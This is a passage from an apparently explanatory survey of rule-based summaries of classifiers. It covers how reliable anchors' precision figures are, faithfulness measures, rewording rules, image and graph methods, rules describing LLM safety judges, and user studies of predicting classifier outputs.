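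There is also no agreed limit on length. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* cites earlier research that recommends at most 32 concepts per explanation, but most of its own explanations use eight or fewer. AReS allows up to seven conditions per rule. Koriche and Bounia cite psychological findings suggesting that people can handle only four or five interacting variables.

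AReS combines weights with hard limits. Rawal and Lakkaraju tuned the weights against limits on coverage, overlap and errors, so the weights were partly a way of meeting those limits. They also recommend running AReS several times with different settings and checking how accuracy changes with the size of the summary.

**Showing the whole trade-off curve** lets users see what an extra rule or a harder change would gain them before they choose. SOGAR, the tree method of Chatzis and colleagues, returns every optimal combination of cost and failures, and *GLOBE-CE* plots coverage against cost. A curve works well for two quantities, but coverage, precision, effort and cost together are hard to plot. The curve also depends on how effort is measured. If only rules are counted, a new concept appears to add no effort, although in Lage and colleagues' experiments one new concept slowed readers about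 as much as five or six extra rules.

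## When are a rule's stated precision and coverage wrong or uninformative?

Anyone who chooses a summary for its precision and coverage needs those figures to hold for the inputs they care about. In the loan model, "I, so approve" has a precision of 75% because half of all applicants have a guarantor. Suppose instead that only one applicant in ten has a guarantor, while income and debt are still evenly split. Among high-income applicants, the model approves the tenth who have a guarantor and half of the rest, those with low debt:

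0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55

The model is the same as before, but the rule's precision has fallen from 75% to 55%. The other rules change in different ways:

| Rule | Precision, half have a guarantor | Precision, one in ten has | Coverage, half have a guarantor | Coverage, one in ten has |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, so approve | 75% | 55% | 50% | 50% |
| G, so approve | 100% | 100% | 50% | 10% |
| no G, so reject | 75% | 75% | 50% | 90% |

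A rule with no exceptions keeps its precision in every population, though its coverage can fall sharply. If a rule has exceptions, its precision depends on how common they are among the cases it covers. For example, the rule "if income is high, approve" would always be wrong in a population where every high-income applicant had high debt and no guarantor.

Anchors measures a rule's precision on altered rows, not real ones, so its estimate can be too high or too low. Suppose a model approves high-income applicants who have low debt or a guarantor. Half of all applicants have high income and high debt, the other half have low income and low debt, and half of each group have a guarantor. The model approves only 50% of the real high-income applicants, because they all have high debt and only half have a guarantor. But when Anchors sets income to high in random rows, half of those rows have low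 debt and half of the rest have a guarantor, so it estimates a precision of 75%. If high income went with low debt instead, the true precision would be 100%, and Anchors would still estimate 75%.

### Testing anchors against every possible input

A sufficient reason guarantees the prediction for every input that meets its conditions, whatever population the input comes from. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, tested how often anchors do the same. They used boosted trees, in which each tree adds a number to one class's score and the model predicts the class with the highest total. They translated every path through every tree into a logical statement, "if these conditions hold, the tree adds this number". A solver could then search for an input that meets an anchor's conditions but gets a different label.

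In one example, a small model labels a pit viper a reptile, and the anchor is "no hair, no milk, not toothed and no fins, so reptile". A toad in the same dataset meets all four conditions, but the model labels it an amphibian. Most birds also meet them, so the anchor probably fails for many ordinary animals. The exact explanation has six conditions: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail.

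Ignatiev and colleagues found exceptions to more than 99% of the anchors on two of the five datasets, and to more than 80% on two others. On the fifth dataset, of Lending Club loans, they found exceptions to only 3%.

An anchor fails this test if it has even one exception, however rare. Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues, in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, therefore measured how common the exceptions are. They used neural networks whose weights and internal signals are all either −1 or 1, so that a logical formula can describe each network exactly. A program called a model counter can estimate how many inputs satisfy such a formula without listing them. The researchers used one to estimate how many inputs meet an anchor's conditions and what share of these get the stated label. That share is the anchor's precision when every combination of feature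 values counts equally.

They did this for 300 anchors on each of three datasets. The precision Anchors reported averaged more than 0.99. The table shows the average gap between the reported precision and the precision from model counting, first for all inputs and then only for inputs that differ from the original in at most half of the free features.

| Data | Gap, all inputs | Gap, nearby inputs |
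|---|---|---|
| Loans | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Income | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Rearrest | 0.25 | 0.21 |

On the income data, the average anchor therefore had a precision of about 0.65 over all inputs, not 0.99.

### What the disagreement is about

Ribeiro and colleagues set out to provide a high probability of the same label on a chosen distribution, not certainty on every possible input, so these results don't contradict their aim. On real test data, the average precision of their anchors was close to or above the 95% target.

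Some of the exceptions may also be impossible, such as a husband who has never married. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) uses background knowledge about the features to discard these. More anchors then count as correct, generally over 60%, but many still have exceptions that the background knowledge allows.

The disagreement is about which inputs matter. A bank describing its usual customers can reasonably ignore combinations of inputs that never turn up, unless its customers are likely to change or applicants can adjust their answers to get a loan. Rare exceptions also matter when someone reasons from the rule as if it were certain, for example to derive the rejection rules from the approval rules. A precision figure means little without the distribution it was calculated on, since the same anchors can have a precision of 0.99 on one distribution and 0.65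 on another.

### Anchors on text

For text, precision and coverage can describe different sets of inputs. *A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2023) shows a positive restaurant review whose anchor consists of the words "great", "not", "bad" and "fine", with a precision of 0.97 and a coverage of 0.12. The coverage means that 12% of real reviews contain these four words. The precision means that the classifier labels 97% of altered copies of this one review positive, where the software has kept the four words and blanked out others at random. The precision therefore gives no direct information about how the classifier labels other reviews that contain the four words.

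The default software also looks for the shortest qualifying anchor, not the one with the widest coverage. Shorter anchors tend to apply to more texts, but an anchor of one rare word can apply to fewer texts than an anchor of two common words.

Random blanking can also make a necessary word disappear from the anchor. Suppose a model labels a review positive only if it contains both "very" and "good". Each word outside the anchor survives half the time, so if "very" occurs m times, the probability that at least one copy survives is

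1 − 1/2ᵐ

This is 93.75% for four copies and 96.9% for five. With a threshold of 95%, a review with four copies of "very" gets the anchor "very, good", while one with five copies gets just "good". Lopardo and colleagues saw the same switch when they ran the software. A reader who sees only "good" would wrongly expect the model to label "good food" positive.

In the opposite error, an anchor includes a word that the model ignores. Lopardo and colleagues prove that an exhaustive search would never include such a word, because the word would make the anchor longer without making it more precise. But when they ran the default software 100 times on a classifier that gave "indie" a weight of zero, the word appeared in four of the ten most frequent anchors. They attribute this to the software's approximate search, which estimates precision from samples, so a useless word can seem helpful by chance.

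### What a rule with exceptions rules out

Even an accurate precision figure may be less informative than it seems. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) study what a reader can conclude with certainty from an explanation. They first published the result in August 2025, with a different definition of "informative".

The current version of the paper starts with all the classifiers that the reader considers possible, such as all decision trees. Learning the prediction for one instance rules out some of these classifiers, and learning the explanation may rule out more. The paper then considers every combination of predictions that the remaining classifiers could give for a random sample of other inputs. The explanation is uninformative if, for samples of any size, it rules out none of the combinations that were possible when the reader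 knew only the prediction.

For numerical features, anchors with a precision below 1 are provably uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth. An anchor becomes informative if the reader knows a limit on the tree's depth, or if the anchor's precision is exactly 1.

The proof builds a tree that fits the anchor but makes any decisions we choose on the sample. Suppose the anchor is "income over £40,000, so approve", with a precision of 95%, and we choose any 1,000 other applicants and a decision for each. A deep enough tree can put each applicant in a box so small that almost nobody else falls into it, and give that box the chosen decision. The boxes barely affect the anchor's precision, and the tree can label the rest of the region over £40,000 so that the precision is exactly 95%. This works even if all 1,000 applicants earn over £40,000 and we choose to reject every one of them,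 so the anchor doesn't rule out any set of decisions on the sample.

The construction fails if the precision is 1, because even a tiny box of rejections would bring the precision below 1. It also fails if the tree's depth is at most K, because the tree then has at most 2ᴷ leaves. Matching a large enough sample can use them all up, and then the precision can't be adjusted.

Adding more anchors doesn't solve the problem, since the result also holds for any finite number of anchors that don't overlap. Günther and colleagues prove a similar result for counterexamples. A counterexample is uninformative about arbitrarily deep trees unless the reader knows that it is the closest one, in which case every input closer to the original must have the original label. They point out that practical search methods don't guarantee finding the closest counterexample.

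How much this matters depends on what the reader wants to conclude. In the proof, the tree is chosen after the 1,000 applicants are known, whereas a real classifier is usually fixed before new applicants arrive. If 1,000 people covered by the rule are drawn at random from the population that the 95% figure describes, the classifier will approve about 950 of them, however complicated it is. It could reject them all, but the chance is negligible. Günther and colleagues leave such probabilistic conclusions to future research, and accept that explanations can be useful for exploring data and finding bugs.

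A rule with high precision can still be wrong about everyone in a small group. If 4% of the people covered by a rule that predicts approval come from one village, the classifier could reject all of them and the rule could still have 95% precision. An applicant from that village can't rely on the rule, and an auditor can't use it to exclude discrimination.

The theorem also depends on numerical features, which allow ever smaller boxes. The loan model has only eight types of applicant, all equally common, so a precision of 75% for "I, so approve" means that the model rejects exactly one of the four high-income types. This rules out many possible models.

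### Precision on the data that produced the rule

A rule's stated precision can also be too high for the population it describes when the same data are used both to find the rule and to measure its precision. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Suppose 100 candidate rules each cover ten different rows of a dataset, and each has a true precision of 80%. Each rule has a 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, chance of being right for all ten of its rows. About 11 of the 100 rules will therefore have a measured precision of 100%, and a search for precise rules will select them. On new data, they will be right only 80% of the time.

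Anyone who can query the classifier can correct the figure by testing the finished rule on fresh inputs. This is harder if the rule predicts real outcomes, such as whether a borrower repays, because each test needs a new case with a known outcome.

RuleCOSI+ merges the rules from a collection of decision trees into a short list and gives each rule's success rate on the training data as its probability. This probability was exactly 100% for more than 70% of the rules, excluding the default rule. A later method, *RCProb* (Obregon, 2026), instead combines two estimates that are more cautious.

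One estimate adds up to five imaginary rows to the real ones that a rule covers. It divides them between the classes according to the probabilities that the original trees give for that region. For example, if a rule is right for all five of its rows and the trees give a probability of 80%, the estimate is

(5 + 5 × 0.8) / (5 + 5) = 0.9

The other estimate uses the frequency of each of the rule's conditions within each class, adding 1 to every count so that no probability is zero, and combines these frequencies as if the conditions were independent. Each condition usually covers more rows than the whole rule does, so these counts are less erratic. For a rule that covers n rows, this estimate gets a weight of n/(n + 50), which is about 0.09 for five rows and 0.5 for 50.

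In a dataset of 90 patients treated for warts, RuleCOSI+ and RCProb both found the rule that treatment succeeds if the patient is 50 or younger and has waited no more than about eight months. The rule was right for all 33 training patients it covered, so RuleCOSI+ gave it a probability of 100%, while RCProb gave it 95.6%. The rule also covered seven new patients, and treatment worked for six of them. The one failure refutes 100% but is compatible with 95.6%, because at that rate a group of seven would include at least one failure about 27% of the time.

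Across 23 datasets, RCProb reduced log-loss, a measure of error in stated probabilities, by a median of 72% for random forests and 63% for boosted trees. It also used about 39% fewer rules, with no detectable loss of classification performance. Log-loss penalises confident mistakes very heavily, so much of the gain probably comes from no longer stating probabilities of 100%. The Brier score, which penalises such mistakes less, did not differ significantly.

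RCProb's probabilities were still too high for rules that rarely applied. For rules that decided fewer than ten new cases, the average overstatement fell from about 20 percentage points to 13.

### Measuring a whole set of explanations

The precision of individual rules doesn't show how reliable a method's explanations are overall. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, propose two measures for this. Both start by drawing a random input and looking at its explanation:

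- **Sufficiency** is the probability that another input *to which this explanation applies* has the same label. For anchors, this is the average precision, with each anchor counted as often as the method gives it.
- **Consistency** is the probability that another input *which receives this same explanation* has the same label.

The two can differ because an explanation may apply to inputs that the method explains in some other way. Suppose a method explains the loan model's decisions like this:

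| Applicants | Decision | Explanation given | Precision of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| four types with a guarantor | approve | guarantor | 100% |
| high income, low debt, no guarantor | approve | high income | 75% |
| three other types without a guarantor | reject | no guarantor | 75% |

Consistency is 100%, because applicants who receive the same explanation always get the same decision. Sufficiency is only 87.5%. For example, "no guarantor" also applies to the approved applicant in the second row, although that person received a different explanation. Sufficiency is more relevant to someone applying the rules to new cases, because they won't know which explanation the method would give.

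Both measures are easy to estimate when a method reuses a few explanations for many inputs. For each input in a sample, Dasgupta and colleagues take the other inputs that have the same explanation (for one measure) or that the explanation applies to (for the other), and calculate the fraction with the same label. If there are no others, they count the score as zero. The sample therefore has to be large compared with the number of different explanations. In one test, they used a decision tree with 2,048 leaves to explain itself, so both true scores were 100%, but the estimate took 4,300 inputs to reach 90%.

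If every explanation is different, their true scores cannot be estimated from a finite sample. Dasgupta and colleagues construct two methods that give identical explanations on any finite sample, although one method's true scores are 100% and the other's are 50%. Short summaries have an advantage here because checking ten rules takes far less data than checking a thousand separate anchors.

Low estimates can be misleading. For film reviews, anchors had an estimated sufficiency of 0.61 and consistency of 0.54, but many of the explanations were rare, and the method counts any explanation it can't check as a failure.

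An anchor's precision can also be far above the threshold set for it. For one person in the income data, a threshold of 0.5 produced an anchor that was right for 95% of the 7,438 test cases it covered. Raising the threshold to 0.95 produced a longer anchor that was right for 98% but covered only 1,690 cases.

Both measures also depend on the population. Dasgupta and colleagues divided the income data into two groups with different shares of high earners and compared four explanation methods. Anchors had the highest consistency in one group (0.934), while SHAP, which scores how much each feature contributes to a prediction, had the highest in the other (0.885).

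### Checks a reader can run

A rule's precision should be measured on data that played no part in finding the rule. The number of cases the rule covers matters as much as the number of inputs tested. As in the anchor search, it takes 59 covered cases without a failure to confirm a precision of at least 95% with 95% confidence. If a rule covers 2% of applicants, getting 59 covered cases takes about 3,000 new applicants. Even then, a precision of 95% is unimpressive if the classifier gives 94% of all applicants the label the rule predicts.

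The fresh data should come from the population in which people will use the rule, and separate figures for each group are more useful than a single average. In the loan model, "I, so approve" is right for everyone with a guarantor and for half of those without one. If debt stays evenly split, readers can calculate the precision for any share of guarantors from these two figures, but not from the overall figure of 75%.

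A reader can search for exceptions to a rule by holding its conditions fixed and looking for changes to other features that flip the label. Many counterexample methods can do this if they allow some features to stay fixed. If the classifier's structure is available and simple enough, a solver can establish whether any exception exists. A search that only queries the classifier can find exceptions but can't prove that there are none. The reader then has to judge whether each exception could really occur. For example, they can dismiss a record that lists someone as both a husband and never married, but not one that describes a high-income applicant with high debt and no guarantor.

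## Can such summaries be built for text, images, graphs and language models?

The loan model's rules are readable because its features have names. An image classifier receives a photograph as a grid of numbers, and a rule such as "pixel 4,012 is brighter than 0.6" means nothing to a reader. Many text classifiers convert words into lists of numbers that are just as hard to read. In a graph, such as a network of papers that cite each other, the prediction for one paper can depend on a neighbour that no other paper has.

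Anchors avoids this problem for a single picture by using patches of it as conditions. But such a rule covers no other pictures, so it is no use in a summary. A summary needs conditions that a reader can check on many inputs, such as "contains a red object", and someone or something has to supply them.

The vocabulary limits what a summary can express. Suppose the vocabulary for the loan model leaves out "guarantor". The rule "high income and low debt, so approve" would still be exact, but it covers only a quarter of applicants. The model approves half of the others, and no combination of income and debt predicts which half.

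Some methods take their vocabulary from a fixed list. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2026) describes a way to explain image classifiers with a ready-made bank of concepts, which misses any relevant concept not in the bank. Other methods train a model to imitate explanations that people have written. Sammani and Deligiannis, in *Zero-Shot Natural Language Explanations*, object that the results then reflect what the annotators wanted, not how the classifier reaches its decisions. A general-purpose language model can generate concepts that nobody listed in advance, but it can also generate ones that the classifier doesn't use.

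### Rewordings that should change nothing

Text at least comes with readable parts. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, looked for rewordings that keep a sentence's meaning but change the prediction. For example, a model that answers questions about pictures gave "pink" for "What color is the tray?" and "green" for "What colour is the tray?". Each such pair is a counterexample that exposes a bug, and the method generalises these pairs into replacement rules:

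1. It takes sentences that the model gets right, translates them into Portuguese and French and back to produce rewordings, and keeps the rewordings that flip the prediction.
2. It turns each change into several candidate rules. "What color is it?" and "Which color is it?" give "What → Which", "What color → Which color" and, with a part of speech in place of a word, "What [noun] → Which [noun]".
3. It discards rules that preserve the meaning less than 90% of the time. "What → Which" fails because it turns "What is he doing?" into "Which is he doing?".
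4. It selects a few rules that together flip as many sentences as possible, using the same greedy method that picks anchors for a summary.

Steps 1 and 3 need a score for similarity of meaning. Let P(x′ | x) be the probability that translating sentence x and back produces x′. The score is

S(x, x′) = min(1, P(x′ | x) / P(x | x))

When a sentence has many good rewordings, the probability is split among them, so each one looks unlikely. Dividing a rewording's probability by the probability of getting the original sentence back makes scores comparable between sentences. Ribeiro and colleagues set the cut-off at 0.0008, based on crowd workers' judgements of which sentence pairs meant the same.

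| Task | Replacement | Correct predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about pictures | What [noun] → Which [noun] | 3.9% |
| Questions about pictures | color → colour | 2.2% |
| Questions about a paragraph | ? → ?? | 3% |
| Film reviews | is → was | 4% |
| Film reviews | movie → film | 2% |

These replacements should not flip any predictions, so a rule that flips even 4% of them matters, although a recourse rule that worked for only 4% of people would be nearly useless. Four replacement rules together flipped more than 10% of the correct answers about pictures.

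Ribeiro and colleagues also asked 26 people with training in machine learning or language processing to write up to ten rules of their own. These rules flipped 3.0% of correct predictions for questions about pictures and 3.3% for film reviews. They then reviewed 20 generated rules for each task and kept those that preserved the meaning. The first ten they kept flipped 14.2% of correct predictions for questions about pictures and 10.9% for film reviews.

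For questions about pictures, though, the experts accepted fewer than nine of the 20 rules on average. One rule they rejected, "on → in", had passed the automatic check. The translation models added errors of their own, and the method relied on people to remove them.

To fix the bugs, the researchers applied the most widely accepted rules to the training data and retrained both models. The share of correct predictions that these rules flipped fell from 12.6% to 1.4% for questions about pictures and from 12.6% to 3.4% for reviews, with no significant change in ordinary accuracy. The test used the same rules as the retraining, so other rewordings may still have caused errors. Both models date from 2018 or earlier, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold for current ones.

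### Putting changes to images into words

Replacement rules can use words from the input, but for images something has to produce the words. Zablocki, Gerard and colleagues (2026), in *GIFT*, use a chain of models to do this:

1. An image generator makes a counterexample for each of many images, changing the picture until the classifier's label flips. This step uses the classifier's gradients, so the classifier can't be a true black box.
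2. A model that handles both images and text describes how each pair of images differs.
3. A language model reads all the descriptions, along with the labels before and after, and proposes general rules such as "class 1 contains a red object".
4. Other models test each proposal. One checks which images contain the concept and how strongly its presence is associated with the label. If the association is strong enough, an image editor adds the concept to images that lack it and removes it from images that have it.

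The fourth step matters because the second and third can introduce mistakes. It measures the share of images whose label changes in the direction the rule predicts, and the net effect, which is that share minus the share whose label changes in the opposite direction. For one classifier, adding or removing a "red object" changed 43.9% of labels as predicted and 1% the other way, a net effect of 42.9%.

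In a preprint first posted in 2024, Zablocki and colleagues trained 12 classifiers on CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes of simple objects. Each classifier had a hidden rule, such as "contains a cyan object", and that rule ranked first in 11 of the 12 cases. For one "red metal object" classifier, the language model generated six candidate rules. The correct one had a net effect of 70.7%, compared with 43.4% for "red object" and 12.6% for "metal object".

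In the one failure, the language model proposed "red object" and "metal object" but never combined them. When the researchers combined them by hand, the net effect rose to 61.6%. Although testing can reject a wrong rule, it can't supply one that the language model missed.

The net effect also differs from precision. With perfect editing, true rules should score close to 100% for these classifiers, but they scored 24% to 72%. Imperfect edits probably account for much of the gap, so these scores are better for ranking rules than for judging how reliable a rule is.

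In the CLEVR test, Zablocki and colleagues left out hidden rules about shape or size because the model that described the differences between images couldn't express changes in either. The success rate therefore applies only to rules that this model's vocabulary could express. When a model described each image separately instead of comparing the images directly, the language model found only 4 of the 12 rules.

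Real photographs gave less tidy results. For a classifier that labels faces "old" or "young", the method proposed 27 concepts, including "low camera angle". These are some of the ones that it went on to test:

| Concept | Association with "old" | Labels changed as predicted | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| receding hairline | 29.9% | 5.0% | 2.0% |
| wrinkles on forehead | 26.4% | 7.0% | 6.5% |
| glasses | 16.5% | 16.0% | 11.5% |
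| glasses, with wrinkles on forehead and around eyes | 65.6% | 28.9% | 26.8% |

A receding hairline had the strongest association of any single concept, but editing it rarely changed the label. Glasses had a weaker association but a larger effect. Even the combination in the last row, which the researchers put together by hand, changed fewer than three labels in ten, so none of these rules comes close to describing the whole classifier.

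The third test used a classifier that predicts from a car's front camera whether the car can turn right. Its makers had deliberately trained it to answer "no" when there were vehicles on the left. The method proposed "dense traffic in left lane", with a net effect of 45%, second only to "dense traffic" at 51%. A language model that had to guess at biases from the meanings of the labels alone did not find this one.

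However, the instructions for describing image differences included an example, written by the researchers, in which a car now blocks the left lane. This may have led the model to report that kind of change, so the result is weaker evidence that the method can find a bias nobody suspects.

A summary can also start from images made for the purpose instead of counterexamples. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) generates images that strongly activate a class and uses a language model to turn them into a description of the classifier. The method needs no dataset, but the choice of words still depends on the language model.

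### Rules for a language model that judges text

Developers increasingly use language models as classifiers, for example to label a user's request "harmful" or "harmless". Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, summarise such judges with rules about concepts. They start with a local method, CLoVE, which explains each decision by what supports it and what counts against it. One judge wrongly labelled a question about cutting the heads off fish as harmful, and the explanation was

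harmful BECAUSE cutting off heads, distressing imagery DESPITE culinary context, genuine inquiry

The judge often outputs only a label, so a second language model writes reasons for each possible label. LIME then finds the words that most affected the judge's label, and a language model removes any concept that those words don't support. Here "cut off" supports the first concept, and "fish" and "cooking" support "culinary context".

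Gajcin and colleagues describe the surviving concepts as causally sufficient to flip the outcome, but the procedure doesn't establish that. It uses LIME to test the effect of words, but never removes a whole concept from the request to see whether the label changes. GIFT does this with images.

The global method, GloVE, puts all the concepts into a graph, grouped by the label they support, and links those that oppose each other in the same explanation. It then simplifies the graph:

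1. It picks a cluster of similar concepts that support the same label.
2. A language model suggests several names for the cluster.
3. A program called FactReasoner estimates the probability that each concept implies each name. GloVE chooses the name that the most concepts imply.
4. Those concepts merge into one, which inherits all their links, and the process repeats.

Each remaining concept u becomes a rule of the form "harmful IF u DESPITE v₁, v₂, …", which applies only if both u and at least one of the opposing concepts v₁, v₂, … are present. Concepts with no links become plain "if" rules.

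Merging can also produce claims that appear in no local explanation. Suppose one request was harmful because of a weapon despite a video-game setting, and another because of an insult despite being a quotation. If "weapon" and "insult" merge into "hostile content", the new rule also covers insults in video games, which were in neither explanation. Gajcin and colleagues prove that merging preserves the links, and they bound the probability that new concepts follow from old ones. The bound weakens with every round of merging. It also covers only the meaning of the concepts, so it doesn't guarantee that the judge gives the label stated in the rule.

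They tested GloVE on two judges, Granite Guardian and LlamaGuard, against GELPE, an earlier method that builds a decision tree from important words. The table gives fidelity:

| Data | Granite Guardian, GloVE | Granite Guardian, GELPE | LlamaGuard, GloVE | LlamaGuard, GELPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 98% | 34% | 97% | 99% |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 95% | 22% | 97% | 99% |
| AgentHarm | 88% | 61% | 93% | 97% |
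| SafeRLHF | 84% | 56% | 70% | 61% |
| OpenAIMod | 83% | 71% | 57% | 68% |
| XSTest | 74% | 52% | 60% | 63% |
| BeaverTails | 71% | 71% | 73% | 73% |

The highest figures, on HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests, are the least informative because both datasets consist of harmful requests, so a summary that always predicted "harmful" might do nearly as well. On the last four datasets, which mix harmful and harmless text, GloVE's fidelity ranged from 57% to 84%. GELPE often matched or beat GloVE's fidelity for LlamaGuard, but those figures overstate GELPE's performance. On XSTest, its F1 score was only 0.08, compared with 0.66 for GloVE, so it seems to have missed nearly every case of one label.

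The naming step can add serious errors. Removing FactReasoner's check lowered fidelity to LlamaGuard on SafeRLHF from 77% to 32%, and to Granite Guardian on SimpleSafetyTests from 99% to 0%, though fidelity rose in a few other cases. The full method's scores differed by up to nine percentage points between this experiment and the main one, so small differences in the table may be noise.

Gajcin and colleagues also consider it a strength of GloVE that its rules are robust to changes in the text. When they pasted unrelated content around the requests in OpenAIMod, the accuracy of the judge, Granite Guardian, fell by 29 percentage points, while the rules' accuracy rose by 4. This robustness would be a strength if the rules were meant to replace the judge, but it is a fault in a description of the judge, because the rules failed to reproduce its new mistakes.

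In a small test, 18 of the researchers' colleagues each saw rules from one of the two methods and predicted the judge's label for ten XSTest requests. They were right 60% of the time with GloVE's rules and 58% with GELPE's. The difference was not significant, and neither score was far above the 50% expected from guessing. However, people who saw GloVE's rules rated them as more useful.

### From graph nodes to general rules

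A graph classifier's features may already be readable, but they are attached to particular nodes. Cora, a standard dataset, contains 2,708 papers linked by citations. Its features record which of 1,433 words each paper contains, and the task is to assign each paper to one of seven topics. In *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs*, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026) explain the behaviour of a type of classifier that adds up weighted features from a paper and from others up to two links away.

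They first find a sufficient reason for each prediction, here a minimal set of words in particular papers that guarantees the topic. Because the classifier only adds, the worst case is easy to compute: delete every other word that favours the predicted topic and keep every word that counts against it. Suppose three words contribute to the lead of "machine learning" over "biology":

| Word | Where it occurs | Contribution |
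|---|---|---|
| neural | the paper itself | +3 |
| gradient | a paper one link away | +2 |
| gene | another paper one link away | −1 |

If only "gradient" is fixed, the worst case is a lead of 2 − 1 = 1, so "gradient" is a sufficient reason. "Neural" alone is also sufficient. The method goes through the words once and drops each one that isn't necessary, so it keeps whichever of the two it tests last. The guarantee covers only deleting words, so adding a new word could still change the topic.

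A reason that names a particular neighbouring paper is little use for other papers. Cavalcante and Rocha therefore replace "gradient in this neighbour" with "gradient in some paper one link away". They then train a decision tree on these conditions to predict the classifier's labels, and each branch of the tree becomes a rule. They compared the result with LogicXGNN, another method that extracts rules from graph classifiers:

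| Data | Fidelity (rules), new method | Fidelity (rules), LogicXGNN |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 90.7% (77) | 78.6% (318) |
| Citeseer | 83.5% (72) | 76.6% (445) |
| PubMed | 99.9% (31) | 69.7% (153) |
| BAShapes (artificial) | 100% (6) | 100% (4) |

Even the shorter summaries are long. The one for Cora has 77 rules with about eight conditions each, or roughly 620 conditions in total, although the ten broadest rules cover 80% of the papers.

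The global rules also lose the guarantee that the local reasons had. The same word at the same distance can have a different weight for another paper, because the weight depends on how the papers are linked. The other paper may also contain stronger words for a rival topic. Cavalcante and Rocha acknowledge that the evidence for the global rules is measured fidelity, not a proof.

Some of the 12-point lead on Cora may arise because the decision tree's inputs already contain information about the classifier's prediction. The condition "gradient, one link away" holds only if the word is part of the paper's sufficient reason. Finding that reason requires the prediction, and every word in it favours the predicted topic over at least one rival. This also means a reader can't apply the rules to a new paper without running the classifier first.

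## Do people predict or audit a classifier better with these summaries?

People can learn little from a summary even when it agrees with the classifier on nearly every input. Researchers measure what people learn by giving them explanations and then asking them to predict the classifier's labels or judge whether the classifier treats one group worse than another.

### Predicting with one or two anchors

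Ribeiro and colleagues compared anchors with LIME in 2018, using 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. The students worked with the income and rearrest data, then with a model that answers questions about pictures.

On the income data, for example, a student first looked through ten of the model's predictions without explanations, then predicted its output for ten new people. The student predicted ten more cases after seeing one explanation, either an anchor or a set of LIME weights, and another ten after seeing a second explanation. On the rearrest data, the same student got the other kind of explanation. For each of two pictures, students predicted the model's answers to 20 questions before and after seeing explanations. Students could always choose "I don't know".

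In the table, precision is the share of attempted cases that people got right, and perceived coverage is the share of all cases they attempted. The last two columns are estimates of how many of all the cases people got right and wrong, calculated by multiplying these averages.

| Task | Explanations seen | Precision | Perceived coverage | Seconds per prediction | Right, of all cases | Wrong, of all cases |
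|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | none | 54.8% | 79.6% | 29.8 | 44% | 36% |
| Income | one LIME | 68.3% | 89.2% | 28.5 | 61% | 28% |
| Income | one anchor | 100.0% | 43.1% | 13.0 | 43% | 0% |
| Income | two LIME | 89.9% | 78.5% | 37.8 | 71% | 8% |
| Income | two anchors | 87.4% | 62.3% | 10.5 | 54% | 8% |
| Rearrest | none | 83.1% | 63.5% | 35.7 | 53% | 11% |
| Rearrest | one LIME | 98.1% | 55.4% | 24.6 | 54% | 1% |
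| Rearrest | one anchor | 97.8% | 24.6% | 14.4 | 24% | 1% |
| Rearrest | two LIME | 72.9% | 63.1% | 24.4 | 46% | 17% |
| Rearrest | two anchors | 95.8% | 45.4% | 19.2 | 43% | 2% |
| Picture 1 | none | 61.5% | 39.8% | 18.7 | 24% | 15% |
| Picture 1 | one LIME | 57.5% | 71.5% | 8.6 | 41% | 30% |
| Picture 1 | one anchor | 93.0% | 31.9% | 5.4 | 30% | 2% |
| Picture 2 | none | 68.4% | 30.8% | 13.9 | 21% | 10% |
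| Picture 2 | one LIME | 76.3% | 54.2% | 11.1 | 41% | 13% |
| Picture 2 | one anchor | 98.9% | 27.3% | 3.7 | 27% | 0% |

With one anchor on the income data, people made no mistakes, but they attempted fewer than half of the cases. With one LIME explanation, they attempted nine in ten and got almost a third of those wrong.

Anchors did not always lead to higher precision than LIME. With two explanations on the income data, people who saw LIME were slightly more precise and attempted more cases. With one explanation on the rearrest data, precision was about 98% for both methods, but people who saw LIME attempted more than twice as many cases.

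In all six comparisons, people using LIME predicted more cases correctly in total. People using anchors made far fewer wrong predictions in four of the comparisons and about the same number in the other two. Anchors therefore suit readers for whom making a wrong prediction is much worse than making no prediction.

People who saw one anchor also seem to have learned more about when not to make a prediction than about the model. On the income data, the share of right answers barely changed and the wrong answers disappeared. On the rearrest data, wrong answers fell from 11% to 1% of cases, but right answers fell from 53% to 24%.

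People with anchors were faster in every comparison. This may be partly because they skipped some cases, and checking that a rule doesn't apply takes less time than adding up weights.

The samples were small. About 13 people saw each kind of explanation on each dataset and answered ten questions per round, so the 100% precision is based on roughly 56 predictions. Seeing a second LIME explanation raised people's precision by 22 percentage points on the income data and lowered it by 25 on the rearrest data. Such large swings suggest that the results depend heavily on which explanations and cases people saw.

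In a poll afterwards, 21 of the 26 students preferred anchors, and 24 thought they would be more precise with them. The other two expected to do better with LIME but had been more precise with anchors.

### When people have to answer every question

Letting people answer "I don't know" favours narrow explanations, because they can skip every case that a rule doesn't cover. People may also predict an accurate classifier's outputs well without understanding it. Someone who knows that managers tend to earn more than cleaners will often match an income classifier by guessing what people actually earn.

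Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed a test to avoid both problems. Participants had to predict the classifier's output for every case, and the classifier was wrong on half of them, so guessing the true label didn't help. The cases they had to predict were separate from the ones that were explained.

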